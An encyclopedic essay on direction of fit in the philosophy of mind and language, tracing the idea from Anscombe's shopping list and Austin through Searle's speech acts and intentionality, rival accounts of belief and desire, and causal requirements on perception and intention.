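# Direction of Fit in Belief, Desire, Perception and Intention, and Its Use in Models of Artificial Agents

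## Two ways a thought can fail to match the world

In the philosophy of mind and language, direction of fit distinguishes mental states that should match the world, such as beliefs and perceptions, from mental states that the world should come to match, such as desires and intentions. If a door is shut, someone who believes it is open has a false belief and ought to give it up. Someone who wants it open has made no mistake, and opening the door would resolve the mismatch. Philosophers call the first direction mind-to-world and the second world-to-mind, with the side that has to change named first.

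Builders of artificial agents adopted the concepts of belief, desire and intention because a program that acts in a changing world needs a record of how things stand, a goal and a chosen course of action. The course has to stay fixed for a while because the program lacks the time to weigh every option at every step. Engineers could also use these familiar terms to explain why a program acted as it did. The ideas came from philosophers who were thinking about people and often used shopping as an example.

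### Content and attitude

One person believes that a door is open, another wants it to be open, a third sees that it is open, and a fourth intends it to be open. All four have the same thing in mind, that the door is open, which philosophers call the content of their mental states. They differ in attitude, which is how they hold that content, whether by believing, desiring, perceiving or intending it. The American philosopher John Searle calls the attitude the psychological mode.

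Jafarov (2019), in *Intentionality and Perception*, a study of Searle's philosophy, uses the open door to illustrate that different attitudes can have the same content. Searle's shorthand, explained in the course notes *The Basic Structure of Intentionality, Action & Meaning*, is S(p), where S is the attitude and p the content. The belief is Bel(the door is open) and, in the same style, the desire is Des(the door is open).

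The content of a thought is also more specific than the part of the world it concerns. In an example of Jafarov's, someone thinks that her laptop is on the table and also that her lovely gadget is on the table. The gadget is the laptop, so the same fact would make both thoughts true, but they are different thoughts because they present the laptop in different ways. Some attitudes take less than a whole proposition as their content. Hating Harry, for example, need not involve a "that" clause.

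This property of being about something is called intentionality, from a Latin word for being directed at a target. The term is misleading because it sounds related to intending, and intentions are only one kind of intentional state. Beliefs, fears and perceptions are also intentional states, but a vague anxiety about nothing in particular is not.

### Conditions of satisfaction

The content of a belief determines what must be the case for the belief to be true. Desires and intentions also have contents, but we don't call them true. Searle therefore uses a wider term, conditions of satisfaction, for what must be the case for a belief to be true, a desire to be fulfilled, or an intention to be carried out. In a passage that Jafarov quotes, Searle considers believing that he will go to the movies tonight, wanting to go, and intending to go. A single event, his going, would make the belief true,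 fulfil the desire and carry out the intention.

The phrase "conditions of satisfaction" has two meanings, as Searle admits. It can refer to a requirement or to the thing that meets the requirement. If I believe that it is raining, the requirement is that it be raining, and the rain, if there is any, meets it. Searle thinks the ambiguity is harmless for anyone who is aware of it, but Jafarov thinks it damages other parts of Searle's theory. The first meaning is the relevant one here, because in that sense even a false belief or a frustrated desire has conditions of satisfaction, which the world does not meet.

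The four people's states have the same content and, at least roughly, the same condition of satisfaction, an open door. (Searle adds a requirement about causes for perceiving and intending.) They differ when the door turns out to be shut. The believer should change her mind. The person who seemed to see an open door has misperceived, so the error is again in the mind, although Kissine (2007) would leave perception off this list because he takes it to be a mental activity, not an intentional state. The person who wants the door open and the one who intends to open it have no such error to correct, and it is the door that has to change.

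Searle makes the point in *Intentionality* (1983) by asking how one could repair the mismatch. I can repair a false belief by changing the belief, but I can't repair an unfulfilled desire by changing the desire. If I stop wanting a door open, the mismatch disappears, but I still haven't got what I wanted. Searle describes this in terms of fault and responsibility, with the belief at fault in the first case and the world in the second. He rightly adds "so to speak", since a door can't literally be responsible for anything. Philosophers disagree about what literal fact the metaphor describes.

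### The shopper and the detective

The standard illustration comes from section 32 of *Intention* (1957) by the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, which Jafarov quotes. A man goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and lists what he buys. If "butter" is on the shopping list but the man comes home with margarine, the mistake is in what he did. Anscombe remarks that if his wife pointed this out, he would hardly respond by crossing out "butter" and writing "margarine". But if the detective has written "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's record, and the detective should cross out the word.

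Anscombe notes that it makes no difference whether the man wrote the shopping list himself or his wife gave it to him. The list expresses an intention in the first case and has the role of an order in the second, but it stands in the same relation to the purchases in both, so the example works for both thought and speech. She also specifies that the disagreement between list and purchases is the only thing wrong. A shopping list can be poor for other reasons, such as including butter when nobody in the house eats it. That would be a mistake in deciding what to buy, and it could happen even if every item in the basket matched the list.

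Anscombe herself was interested in what she called practical knowledge, the knowledge people have of their own intentional actions, which she thought does not come from observation. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she used the shopping list as a model of how this practical thought bears on action, and the detective's record as a model of ordinary knowledge of fact. Philosophers only later used the story to distinguish beliefs from desires.

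Searle's *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975) retells the example in a supermarket. The shopper's list has beans, butter, bacon and bread on it, and the detective writes down each item as it goes into the cart. If all goes well, the two men leave the store with identical lists, which shows that nothing in the words gives a list its direction of fit. The direction comes from what people are using the list for, and it shows up only in how they treat an error. If the bacon turns out to be pork chops, the detective can correct his error by changing the word on his list, but the shopper can't fix his that way.

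The story fits intentions and orders better than it fits desires. A shopper who buys margarine has made a mistake. But if I want sunshine tomorrow and it rains, nobody has made a mistake, because there was no action to get wrong. So when philosophers extend the world-to-mind direction from intentions to desires, they have to make a weaker claim, that any match should come from a change in the world.

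### Where the phrase came from

Anscombe never used the phrase "direction of fit", which is older than her book and at first had a different meaning. Austin (1953), in *How to Talk*, describes a toy world in which every item belongs to exactly one type and speakers have only one form of sentence, such as "1227 is a rhombus", where the number refers to an item and the noun names a type. A speaker can arrive at this sentence in two ways. The speaker may be given item 1227 and look for a name that fits it, or be given the name "rhombus" and look for an item that fits it. Austin called this a difference in direction of fit, and compared it to the difference between having a nut and looking for the right bolt and having a bolt and looking for the right nut.

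Both speakers are making assertions, so if 1227 is really a square, both have said something false. The second speaker is a little like Anscombe's shopper in going to find the thing that answers to a word, but Austin is classifying the sentence the speaker utters on producing the item. His distinction does not cover orders, wishes or intentions. Austin also distinguished cases where the sense of the word is in question from cases where the type of the item is, and called this the onus of match. That name is closer to the later talk of responsibility for fitting, but this distinction too only separates some assertions from others.

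Searle joined Austin's phrase to Anscombe's idea and applied the result to speech in general. He later recalled writing the taxonomy paper in the summer of 1971, while teaching a course on speech acts in Buffalo, and waiting years for the volume containing it to appear. *Foundations of Illocutionary Logic* (1985), which Searle wrote with the logician Daniel Vanderveken, attributes the expression to Austin in a footnote and adds that the idea is closer to Anscombe.

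### Four directions of fit in speech

An utterance has two components, much as a thought does. "You will leave the room" and "Leave the room!" have the same content, that the hearer will leave the room, but the first is normally a prediction and the second an order. Philosophers call the component that differs illocutionary force, and it plays roughly the role in speech that attitude plays in thought. In Searle's account, a person who states something expresses a belief, a person who promises expresses an intention, and a person who gives an order expresses a desire. This holds even for liars, who express beliefs they do not have. The account also explains why "I promise to come, but I do not intend to" sounds odd, while "He promised to come, but he did not intend to" does not.

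Searle and Vanderveken hold that there are "four and only four" directions of fit in language. An assertion such as "The roof is leaking" has the word-to-world direction because its content should match a state of affairs that exists independently of the speaker's words. An order such as "Leave the room!" has the world-to-word direction because the hearer is supposed to make the world match its content. We describe an order as obeyed or disobeyed, not as true or accurate. A promise also has the world-to-word direction, but the speaker is the one who must bring about the match.

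Searle assigns the double direction of fit to what he calls declarations. When an employer tells an employee "You're fired", the words end the job by representing it as over. With a few exceptions, such as giving something a name, a declaration works only inside an institution, like a company, a church or a court, and only when the speaker has the right position in it. In a mixed case that Searle describes, an umpire who calls a runner out also makes a factual claim. The claim may be wrong, but if the call stands, the runner is out for the purposes of the game. The umpire can therefore lie in making the call, which is not possible when declaring war. Laitinen rejects the double direction, arguing in *Against representations with two directions of fit* that no representation can have both directions.

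The last direction of fit is the empty direction. A person who says "I apologize for stepping on your toe" takes for granted that the accident happened and expresses regret over it, rather than reporting it or trying to bring it about. Searle finds a trace of this in English grammar, which allows "I apologize for stepping on your toe" but not "I apologize that I stepped on your toe".

The claim that there are only these four directions of fit is appealing because two yes-or-no questions have only four possible pairs of answers. The questions are whether an utterance's words should match the world, and whether the world should come to match its words. But direction of fit does not fully classify speech acts. Searle wanted to base his whole taxonomy on it but could not, because promises and requests are different acts with the same direction of fit. A promise commits the speaker, while a request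 tries to get the hearer to act without necessarily creating an obligation. He tried to reduce one to the other, failed, and kept them separate, calling the result inelegant. His scheme therefore has five basic kinds of speech act but only four directions of fit.

In *Intentionality*, Searle applied the scheme to mental states. Beliefs correspond to statements, desires to orders, and intentions to promises. Being sorry that I stepped on your foot corresponds to an apology. It is neither true nor false, and nobody could fulfil it, so it has no direction of fit of its own. According to Jafarov, Searle suggests that such a state contains others that do, namely the belief that I stepped on your foot and the desire that I had not. Assumptions are harder to classify. Someone who supposes for the sake of argument that the door is open does not have to believe it or want it, and if the door is shut,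 neither the supposition nor the door needs correcting.

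## What makes a state descriptive or directive

Searle's talk of fault does not explain what makes one state descriptive, like a belief, and another directive, like a desire or an intention. Frost (2012) points out in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises* that Searle treats direction of fit as primitive and never says what kind of responsibility he has in mind.

Other philosophers have tried to state the difference literally. Some describe what ought to change when a state's content does not match the world, and some describe what tends to change. Others look to the person's further intentions or to how the person regards the content. Any account has to classify ordinary beliefs and desires correctly, and one meant to explain what beliefs and desires are cannot take those concepts for granted.

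### What ought to change

Mark Platts gave the normative reading its usual wording in *Ways of Meaning* (1979), although he had doubts about it. He wrote that a false belief has failed and its holder should discard it. A desire has not failed merely because the world does not match it, and the world, "crudely", should change to fit the desire. On this reading, whether a state is a belief or a desire depends on what ought to happen after a mismatch, whatever actually happens.

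The normative reading has an advantage because people cling to false beliefs and drop desires for silly reasons. A man who refuses to admit that he left the stove on still believes that it is off. On the normative reading, his state is a belief because he ought to change his mind, even if he never will.

It is unclear what "should" means in the claim that the world should change to fit a desire. Frost gives the example of somebody who wants to commit a murder out of curiosity. There is no moral sense in which the world should change to suit him. Frost also considers several other meanings. "Should" can't mean that the change would be good for the person, since a belief can be good for the person who holds it and still be mistaken. It could mean that the change would be rational, but then we would already need to know how rationality in action differs from rationality in belief, which is close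 to what we wanted direction of fit to explain.

The most plausible remaining candidate is a bare standard of correctness, like the one a score sets for a pianist. Even this may be too weak to determine what anyone should do. In an example Frost takes from Gideon Rosen, there is a correct way to play the *Hammerklavier* sonata, but a pianist who wants to make someone laugh may have a good reason to play it incorrectly.

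Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, raise more basic objections. On a normative reading, one ought to believe that p only if p is the case, whereas a desire that p can be proper when p is not the case. They object that this rule relies on a difference between being true and being fulfilled, which is what needed explaining. They also argue that the normative reading gets the order of explanation wrong. Just as murder is wrong because of non-moral facts about the killing, beliefs should track the world because of the kind of state they already are, so the rule can't be what makes them beliefs.

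Predictions also raise a problem for direction of fit. Suppose I believe that it will rain tomorrow, you want it to rain tomorrow, and the day turns out dry. Kissine (2007), in *Direction of Fit*, observes that in both cases the world did not develop as someone had in mind, so it is unclear why the world is at fault only in your case. Searle can answer that I correct the mismatch by changing my belief, whereas you do not correct it by changing your desire. Kissine accepts that rational people respond this way once they learn it stayed dry, but he thinks this does not explain, in literal terms, how the two states differ.

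Kissine's own answer is causal. My prediction that it will rain tomorrow has to rest on something that connects me with that rain, such as a bank of cloud that I have seen and that could produce it. Your desire for rain needs no such connection, and any rain will fulfil it. Kissine develops this account for beliefs based on perception. For beliefs based on memory and hearsay, he says only that he is confident something similar can be done.

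Suppositions made for the sake of argument are even harder to classify, because they need no correcting when they are false. Velleman (1992) points out in *The Guise of the Good* that they resemble beliefs more than desires, because someone who supposes that the door is open already treats it as open. Asking whether a state is correct, instead of whether it should change, helps a little. A premise that a mathematician assumes in order to refute it is incorrect, even though she has no reason to drop it halfway through the proof. But fantasies remain a problem, as Archer notes in *Reconceiving Direction of Fit*, because being false does not make a fantasy incorrect.

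Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, tries to repair the normative reading by defining beliefs as states that we have reason to change in light of the world, and desires as states that give us reason to change the world. Paar (2025), in *Normative Direction of Fit in Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, quotes Gregory's definition of desire, which says that a state with the content p is a desire if, when p is not the case, the state gives you a subjective reason to make it the case. Roughly, a subjective reason is a reason from the agent's own point of view, and other reasons can outweigh it. If I want the door open, I have some reason to open it, even when a baby asleep in the next room is a better reason to leave it shut.

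This version no longer implies that the world ought to match the would-be murderer's desire. It still implies that he has some reason to kill, which many people will find hard to accept. Gregory argues that his account survives two of Sobel and Copp's objections, and Paar considers it an improvement on the accounts of Michael Smith and Lloyd Humberstone described below. But Gregory has a substantive disagreement with Sobel and Copp about the order of explanation. He holds that normative relations determine whether a state is a belief or a desire, while they hold that a state has those relations because it is a belief or a desire.

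### What tends to change

Michael Smith, a defender of Hume's view of motivation, distinguishes belief from desire by what each does, without using "ought". In a passage of *The Moral Problem* (1994) that Sobel and Copp quote, he says that people tend to lose the belief that p when they have a perception with the content that not-p. A desire that p usually survives such a perception, and it disposes the person to make p true. For example, a woman who believes a door is open will normally stop believing it when she sees that the door is shut, but if she wants it open, she will go on wanting that and may get up to open it.

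This reading appeals to anyone who wants to know how beliefs and desires work, because it mentions only causes and effects. It also fits many everyday cases. In an example of Kissine's, someone who learns that the president of France does not like oysters can't go on believing that the president likes them, but can easily go on wanting that to be true.

Sobel and Copp call Smith's passage an admirable expression of the idea but argue that his definition fails. In one of their examples, Fred is sure that it will not rain. He sees storm clouds approaching and agrees that it looks like rain, but remains just as sure. In another, Jim is sure that 2 + 2 = 4, and no appearance could shake him. If beliefs tend to give way to contrary appearances, as Smith's definition says, neither man seems to have a belief. Yet it would be absurd to say that Fred merely wishes for a dry day.

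Some desires also fade when they should endure. Sue roots for the San Francisco 49ers, but she changes teams whenever hers starts to lose. While she is a 49ers fan, she really does want them to win, even though the desire will disappear once she sees them losing. For some difficult desires, Smith suggests that a person who wants something would buy a ticket in a lottery that offered it as a prize. Sobel and Copp reply that this can't help with Sue, because she wants her team to win a contest, and a win handed out as a prize would not be a win in a contest.

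Smith says "tends to" and "very roughly", so Fred's case alone does not refute him. A glass wrapped in foam is still fragile even if it never breaks, and Fred's belief may likewise have a tendency to yield that his stubbornness blocks. This is harder to say about Jim. Sobel and Copp also give an example in which the tendency seems to be missing for a good reason. An experienced driver on a hot, dry road sees what looks like a puddle ahead, but she has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry because she knows that such appearances are misleading.

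A perception seems to displace a belief only if the person takes it to be accurate. In ordinary English, a driver who perceives that the road is wet believes that it is wet, so if Smith meant "perception" in that sense, he would be explaining belief in terms of belief. His phrase "a perception with the content that not p" avoids this circularity because it covers appearances that the person does not trust, but it also makes the puddle a counterexample. Sobel and Copp consider adding that the person must treat the perception as evidence, but they point out that treating something as evidence is itself a belief.

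They also try letting the new state be any state with the content that not-p. This fails because a new state can drive out desires and intentions as well as beliefs. A new desire not to visit Paris can drive out an intention to go there, and settled contentment with never having seen Paris can drive out the desire to see it. *Direction of Fit Accounts of Belief and Desire Revisited* (2010) raises the circularity charge again, describing Smith's perception-like state as one that looks and functions like a belief.

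How much the circularity matters depends on whether Smith was offering an analysis of belief. Humberstone thought he clearly was not, while Sobel and Copp think he was. In a footnote that Frost discusses, Smith recommends talking directly about patterns of dispositions because he finds the phrase "direction of fit" often too slack. Sobel and Copp reach a similar position. They allow that beliefs and desires may differ in many of their functions, including their roles in inference, and reject only the idea that a single difference in fit could separate them.

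Hope is another difficult case. G. F. Schueler, in a 1991 article that Jafarov discusses, says that if I know that today is Sunday, I can't hope that tomorrow is not Monday. Hoping seems to be a kind of wanting, but it stops when a person learns there is no chance, so in this respect it behaves like a belief. Jafarov replies that the sensitivity to facts belongs to a belief on which the hope is based. He compares the case of Anna, who wants a car that costs 9,000 euros, realises she can't afford it, and forms a desire for a cheaper one. Her belief about her money has to match the facts, and her new desire only depends on that belief. This seems right about Anna, but it doesn't solve the problem for Smith's definition, which considers only whether a state fades, not why.

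### Intentions about one's own attitudes

Lloyd Humberstone (1992) agrees with the normative reading that a false belief is a mistake, and he wants to know where the standard comes from. He finds it in the psychology of the person who has the belief. In his view, having a belief or a desire involves a second, higher-order intention that concerns it. Frost gives his two formulas:

- for belief, Intend(¬Bp / ¬p)
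- for desire, Intend(p / Wp)

A person who has beliefs intends not to believe that p, given that p is false. A person who has desires intends p to be true, given that she wants it to be.

The formulas are attractive because they show the contrast in direction. The formula for belief takes a fact about the world as given and requires the mind to conform to it, while the formula for desire takes the state of mind as given and requires the world to conform. The account also explains why a false belief can be a mistake even when it comforts the believer. It goes against one of her own intentions.

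Humberstone's account works less well for desires that people would rather not have. A man who has given up smoking may crave a cigarette without intending to smoke one, but the formula for desire implies that he does intend to. Humberstone conceded that "intend" was the wrong word but did not supply the right one. Frost calls the missing attitude a "humberstention" and doubts that it exists.

Humberstone's account is circular because it explains both directions of fit by means of an intention, which already has the world-to-mind direction. It also requires believers to have intentions about which beliefs to have, and a toddler hardly has such intentions despite having plenty of beliefs. Frost suggests keeping the formulas but replacing "intend" with "the standard is". That returns us to the normative reading and the question of what kind of standard it is.

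### Content as true or as to be made true

Velleman locates the difference between belief and desire in how a person regards the content. Someone who believes that the door is open regards this as a fact, while someone who wants it open regards the same content as something to be made true, or in Velleman's phrase as "a pattern for the world to follow". He does not mean that the person has an extra thought about the content. If believing that the door is open consisted in judging that its content is true, that judgment would be another belief in need of the same analysis, and so on without end.

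Suppositions are no longer a problem on this reading. Someone who supposes or fantasises that the door is open regards it as open, just as a believer does. According to Velleman, the three differ in how they regulate the attitude. The believer keeps the belief only until the evidence goes against it, the supposer keeps the supposition for as long as it helps the argument, and the fantasiser keeps the fantasy for the excitement it provides. Velleman calls this the aim of an attitude. Belief and supposition have the same direction of fit, but only belief aims at truth.

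Desires, hopes and wishes also share a direction of fit but differ in other ways. A person can wish for what seems impossible and hope for what already seems to be the case, but in Velleman's view can desire only what seems attainable. This suggests an answer to Schueler, which is that any limits on hope may come from how people regulate hoping and so give no reason to assign it the direction of fit of a belief.

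Velleman denies that regarding something as to be made true is the same as judging it to be good, since a young child can want things before having the concept of something being worth wanting. Velleman accepts that having a desire often gives a person a reason to act, but she may be moved by a desire she is unaware of, and then she cannot be guided by that reason. This could be a difficulty for Gregory if a subjective reason must be one the agent can use.

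Velleman's reading covers more cases than the others but explains less. "Regarding as to be made true" sounds like another name for wanting and similar attitudes, and he does not say how one could tell from outside which way a person, or anything else, regards a content. Frost complains that Velleman has changed the subject, because in his account nothing has to fit anything. A false supposition is not a mistake and does not need correcting, so it is unclear what the word "fit" adds.

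Archer offers a test that would support Velleman's grouping. Given the premise that if the office door is shut, Professor Smith is away, the statement "The office door is shut" implies that Professor Smith is away, but the order "Shut the office door!" does not, because the door may still be open. Archer thinks that attitudes differ in the same way. Beliefs, suppositions and fantasies can all be premises in arguments where the truth of the premises guarantees the truth of the conclusion, but a desire that the door be shut cannot. For example, someone playing Harry Potter at a convention can validly reason that, since he is Harry Potter, Voldemort killed his parents, although he believes neither claim.

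Orders may have their own logic. "Fight for freedom or acquiesce to authoritarianism!" and "Do not acquiesce to authoritarianism!" seem to imply "Fight for freedom!" If this argument is valid, it is because anyone who satisfied the first two orders would satisfy the third, and its validity does not depend on truth. Archer therefore holds that a state has the mind-to-world direction if its content and attitude together make something that can be true or false. Whether the person should revise the state is a separate question, which depends on the state's aim.

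This test sorts the cases well, but as an explanation it faces the objection Sobel and Copp raise against the normative reading, because it assumes the difference between being true and being satisfied. Archer can reply that we understand that difference independently, because we can see which arguments work. That would be enough to classify the states of a creature whose reasoning we can follow.

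### Whether the two directions are mirror images

Frost thinks that the whole project rests on a mistake. Talk of opposite directions suggests that a single relation, "ought to fit", holds between mind and world in one order for beliefs and in the reverse order for desires. That would explain why there are exactly two directions of fit in thought, but then swapping mind and world in an account of one direction should produce an account of the other. The accounts above do not pass this test. Smith's definition gives belief one disposition and desire two. On Gregory's account, beliefs are states that we have reason to change, while desires are sources of reasons.

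Frost argues that no better wording would help, because beliefs and intentions are asymmetrical. Every false belief is mistaken, but an unfulfilled intention may involve no mistake in the world. In an example of Anscombe's, a man sets out to buy shark tackle in Oxford, where no shop sells it. He never begins to buy any, so no purchase could be at fault. Beliefs and intentions also differ in content, since people can have beliefs about any subject but usually intend things that they themselves will do. A theorist could ignore this and allow intentions and desires with any content, such as that 2 + 2 = 4, but would then lose the connection with action that made them interesting.

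It is also odd to blame the world for a mismatch. If I can't get into last year's jeans, it is petulant to say that they ought to fit me, because jeans, unlike agents, can't notice the problem and correct it. When I intend to do something and get it wrong, the failure is in my own performance. Frost concludes that mind and world can't be opposed in this case, since a person acting is as much an instance of mind as a person believing.

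Like Anscombe, Frost prefers to distinguish between the mistake of having a false belief and the mistake of botching what one is doing. A person who thinks "Now I press Button A" may press Button B out of clumsiness, without any false belief about where the buttons are. This contrast doesn't directly involve desires, since an unfulfilled desire need not involve either mistake.

This is a strong argument against anyone who needs two symmetrical categories that together cover every thought. It is weaker against someone who only wants to distinguish beliefs from intentions, since Frost also thinks the difference is important and wants to describe it directly. Few of the people who developed these theories were fully committed to the symmetry. Frost observes that Platts, Smith and Velleman all expressed doubts about the term "direction of fit" or moved away from its usual meaning, largely in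 footnotes.

### What the Humean theory of motivation needs

Philosophers have often used direction of fit to support the Humean theory of motivation, named after the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. According to this theory, beliefs never move anyone to act without a separate desire. Law, in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, calls it "pretty standard" in the philosophy of mind. In an example of Velleman's, someone looks at his watch because he wants to know the time and believes he can find out by looking. If he had no interest in the time, the same belief would not lead him to look.

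Humeans use direction of fit to explain why every action should require a desire. Being motivated means having a goal, and having a goal means being in a state that the world should match. Beliefs have the opposite direction of fit, so the goal must come from a desire.

The argument for the Humean theory works only if direction of fit determines what a state can cause. On the normative reading it does not, because a rule about when someone should give up a belief leaves open what the belief might lead her to do. Archer's test has the same limitation. Smith's reading is about causes, but his definitions allow a single state both to fade when perceptions contradict it and to dispose a person to act. Opponents of the theory think that moral judgments can lead to action without a prior desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing John McDowell and T. M. Scanlon, describes a related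 objection that judging something good disposes a person to act just as desiring it does, although the two states are very different. If every reading fails, the Humean theory may still be true, but its defenders will have to argue for it from how people actually come to act.

The table compares the main readings on four of the difficult cases.

| Reading | Stubborn belief | Fading or unwanted desire | Supposing for the sake of argument | False prediction and unfulfilled desire |
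|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normative, including Gregory's version | Works, since Fred still has reason to reconsider | Works if even an unwanted desire gives some reason to act | Fails, since nothing needs to change | Separates them, but the norm itself needs explaining |
| Dispositional (Smith) | Fails, unless the belief has a blocked tendency to yield | Fails for Sue, whose desire fades | Fails, since a supposition can outlast the perception without prompting action | Unclear, since a desire for rain on a given day may also fade once the day is dry |
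| Higher-order intention (Humberstone) | Works if Fred intends to avoid false beliefs | Fails for the former smoker | Fails, since the person need not intend to drop a false supposition | Separates them by the intentions involved |
| True or to be made true (Velleman) | Works | Works | Works | Works, but "regarding" needs explaining |
| Role in inference (Archer) | Works | Works | Works | Works, but takes the idea of truth for granted |

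## What causes what in perception and in intention

A belief can be true by luck. Suppose a woman dreams that a yellow station wagon is parked outside her house, wakes up still believing it for no good reason, and happens to be right. Now suppose that her curtains are closed and a high fever gives her the visual experience of a yellow station wagon in the street. By chance, a wagon just like it is parked exactly where she seems to see one. Her experience matches the street, but she doesn't see the wagon, because the wagon did not help cause her experience.

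Direction of fit can't explain this difference, because belief and perception have the same one. Desire and intention also share a direction of fit but differ in a similar way. Kissine observes that if I want a glass of water, I have what I want once I get one, no matter how I got it. But if I intend to lift my arm and somebody else lifts it with a rope and pulley, I have not carried out my intention.

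Searle therefore adds a second distinction, the direction of causation, which is whether the world has to cause the mental state or the mental state has to cause a change in the world. People sometimes do by accident exactly what they intended to do. This is a problem for the view that intentions work just as beliefs and desires do, so that an intention is satisfied if and only if the person performs the action. In *Intention and action*, a chapter of *Intentionality*, Searle notes that intentions seem "at first sight" to work this way.

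### Searle's formulas

In Searle's shorthand, the belief that a yellow station wagon is there is Bel(there is a yellow station wagon there). One might expect the visual experience to have the same content and to differ only in attitude. But in a formula that Jafarov (2015), in *Searle on the Intentional Content of Visual Experiences*, quotes, Searle gives the experience an extra clause. Slightly shortened, it reads:

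- Vis Exp(there is a yellow station wagon there, and its being there is causing this visual experience)

The word "this" picks out the experience itself. Searle calls such states causally self-referential, because their conditions of satisfaction mention the state and require it to be a cause or an effect. His formulas for intentions, which *The Basic Structure of Intentionality, Action & Meaning* sets out, have the same form:

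- PI(I raise my arm, and this prior intention causes me to raise it)
- IA(my arm goes up, and this intention in action causes it to go up)

A person forms a prior intention (PI) before acting. For example, I might decide during a meeting to raise my arm when the chair calls for a vote. An intention in action (IA) is present in the raising itself, and the closest ordinary word for it is "trying". People often act intentionally without a prior intention. *The content of intentions* (Pacherie, 2000) repeats Searle's example of someone who is thinking about a philosophical problem and suddenly gets up and starts pacing about the room.

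In the two formulas for intentions, the prior intention is about an action, my raising my arm, while the intention in action is about a movement, my arm's going up, which could happen without my doing anything. Searle thinks that an action consists of an intention in action and the movement it causes. If we put these parts into the formula for the prior intention, we get a longer version that Pacherie discusses. In this version, the prior intention causes an intention in action, which presents my arm as going up and causes it to go up.

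Pacherie mentions two medical cases that help to distinguish trying from moving. William James described a patient with an anaesthetised arm who, with his eyes shut, tries to raise it on request while someone holds it still. When he opens his eyes, he is surprised that the arm has not moved. In Searle's terms, he had an intention in action without the movement. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield made a patient's hand move by applying an electrode to the motor cortex. The patient felt the hand move but had no experience of moving it, so Searle would say that the intention in action was missing.

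Searle holds that causation runs in opposite directions in perception and action. When I see a flower and remember it later, the flower causes my visual experience, which causes my memory. When I plan to raise my arm and then do so, my plan (a prior intention) causes my trying (an intention in action), which causes the movement. Memories and prior intentions can concern something that is not happening now, so Searle says they represent things. He says that visual experiences and intentions in action present things, because they put a person in direct touch with what is happening.

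The table applies Searle's two distinctions to six states.

| State | Direction of fit | Direction of causation | Causally self-referential? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Mind-to-world | None required | No |
| Perception | Mind-to-world | The thing perceived must cause the experience | Yes |
| Memory | Mind-to-world | The thing remembered must cause the memory | Yes |
| Desire | World-to-mind | None required | No |
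| Prior intention | World-to-mind | The intention must cause the action | Yes |
| Intention in action | World-to-mind | The intention must cause the movement | Yes |

Searle uses the same labels for direction of fit and direction of causation, which can be confusing because the two run opposite ways. Perception, for example, has a mind-to-world direction of fit but a world-to-mind direction of causation. They are reversed because, if the match between mind and world is to be more than luck, the side that is supposed to match the other must depend on it. My experience is supposed to match the wagon, so the wagon has to produce the experience. Likewise, my intention has to produce my arm's movement, because the movement is supposed to match the intention.

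Beliefs and desires have causes and effects too. Rain can cause me to believe that it is raining, and wanting a drink of water can cause me to drink some. Searle calls both intentional causation. But the causal connection is not part of what makes the belief true or the desire fulfilled.

### The mirror and the rope

In *The Causal Theory of Perception* (1961), the British philosopher Paul Grice gives a famous argument for a causal requirement on seeing. Suppose I seem to see a pillar in front of me, and there is a pillar there. Unknown to me, a mirror stands between me and that pillar and reflects a different pillar that looks similar. Grice thinks it would be right to say that I see the reflected pillar, not the one behind the mirror.

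PhilPapers' *the causal theory of perception* gives a version of the case in which a red ball is hidden at precisely the distance and in the direction where I seem to see one. My experience is as accurate as it could be, yet I don't see the hidden ball. *Folk intuitions about the causal theory of perception* describes the usual diagnosis, which is that I don't see the ball because it has no causal connection to my experience.

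Searle's formula gives the right result for the hidden ball. A red ball is there, but it isn't causing my experience, so the experience does not meet its conditions of satisfaction. The reflected ball is a more awkward case. It is causing my experience, and by Grice's reasoning I do see it, but it isn't where it seems to be, so under the formula the experience is unsatisfied. This is not quite a mistake, because Grice was asking which object a person sees, while Searle's formula concerns whether the whole experience is correct, and I can see something while being wrong about where it is.

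It is hard to distinguish illusions from hallucinations with this formula. If a white station wagon looks yellow to me under a yellow street lamp, I am seeing a wagon but getting its colour wrong. Yet because there is no yellow wagon there, the formula is not satisfied, just as it would not be if I were hallucinating one in an empty street.

Searle could use a solution from his own account of beliefs. Kissine discusses an example by the philosopher Tyler Burge in which someone sees a man approaching through fog and believes he is wearing a red cap. Searle divides the content of this belief into two parts, that a man over there is causing the experience and that he has a red cap on. We could similarly divide the experience of the wagon into "there is a wagon there causing this experience" and "it is yellow". Only the claim about colour is false under the street lamp, whereas in the empty street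 there is no wagon for either claim to be about.

Somebody could raise my arm by pulling a rope tied to it. If I am thinking of something else, I have no intention in action. If I happen to be trying to raise my arm at that moment but only the rope lifts it, I have an intention in action, but it does not cause my arm to go up. And if I planned to raise my arm at noon and somebody pulls it up at noon before I start, I have not carried out my plan, because I haven't raised my arm.

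Not everyone accepts the argument from the mirror. As *Folk intuitions about the causal theory of perception* notes, the argument's defenders want to show that the causal connection is conceptually necessary, so that anyone who understands what seeing is must accept it. A critic could agree that light from objects always causes us to see them, but reply that people learned this by studying light and eyes. Searle's table would then still be accurate about human vision, but its causal entry for perception would no longer follow from the nature of the state.

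*Objects, Seeing, and Object-Seeing* raises a different objection to Grice, that the causal relation he describes makes no difference to how things look. It can't explain why a ball looks like a solid thing that one could catch, while a patch of colour does not. This objection applies less to Searle's version because he puts the causal relation into the content of the experience, though doing so is controversial.

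### Deviant chains

The rope example shows that an intention has to cause the action. But causing it is not enough, because a state of mind can cause what it is about in the wrong way. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

The American philosopher Donald Davidson thought that what makes something an action is that the person's beliefs and desires cause it, but he also found an example that poses a problem for this view. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief have caused the movement they gave him a reason to make, but he did not let go intentionally.

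Searle discusses a case that goes back to Roderick Chisholm, in which a nephew intends to kill his uncle. Planning the murder as he drives makes the nephew so agitated that he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. He has killed his uncle, and his intention to do so is part of the cause, but he has not carried out that intention.

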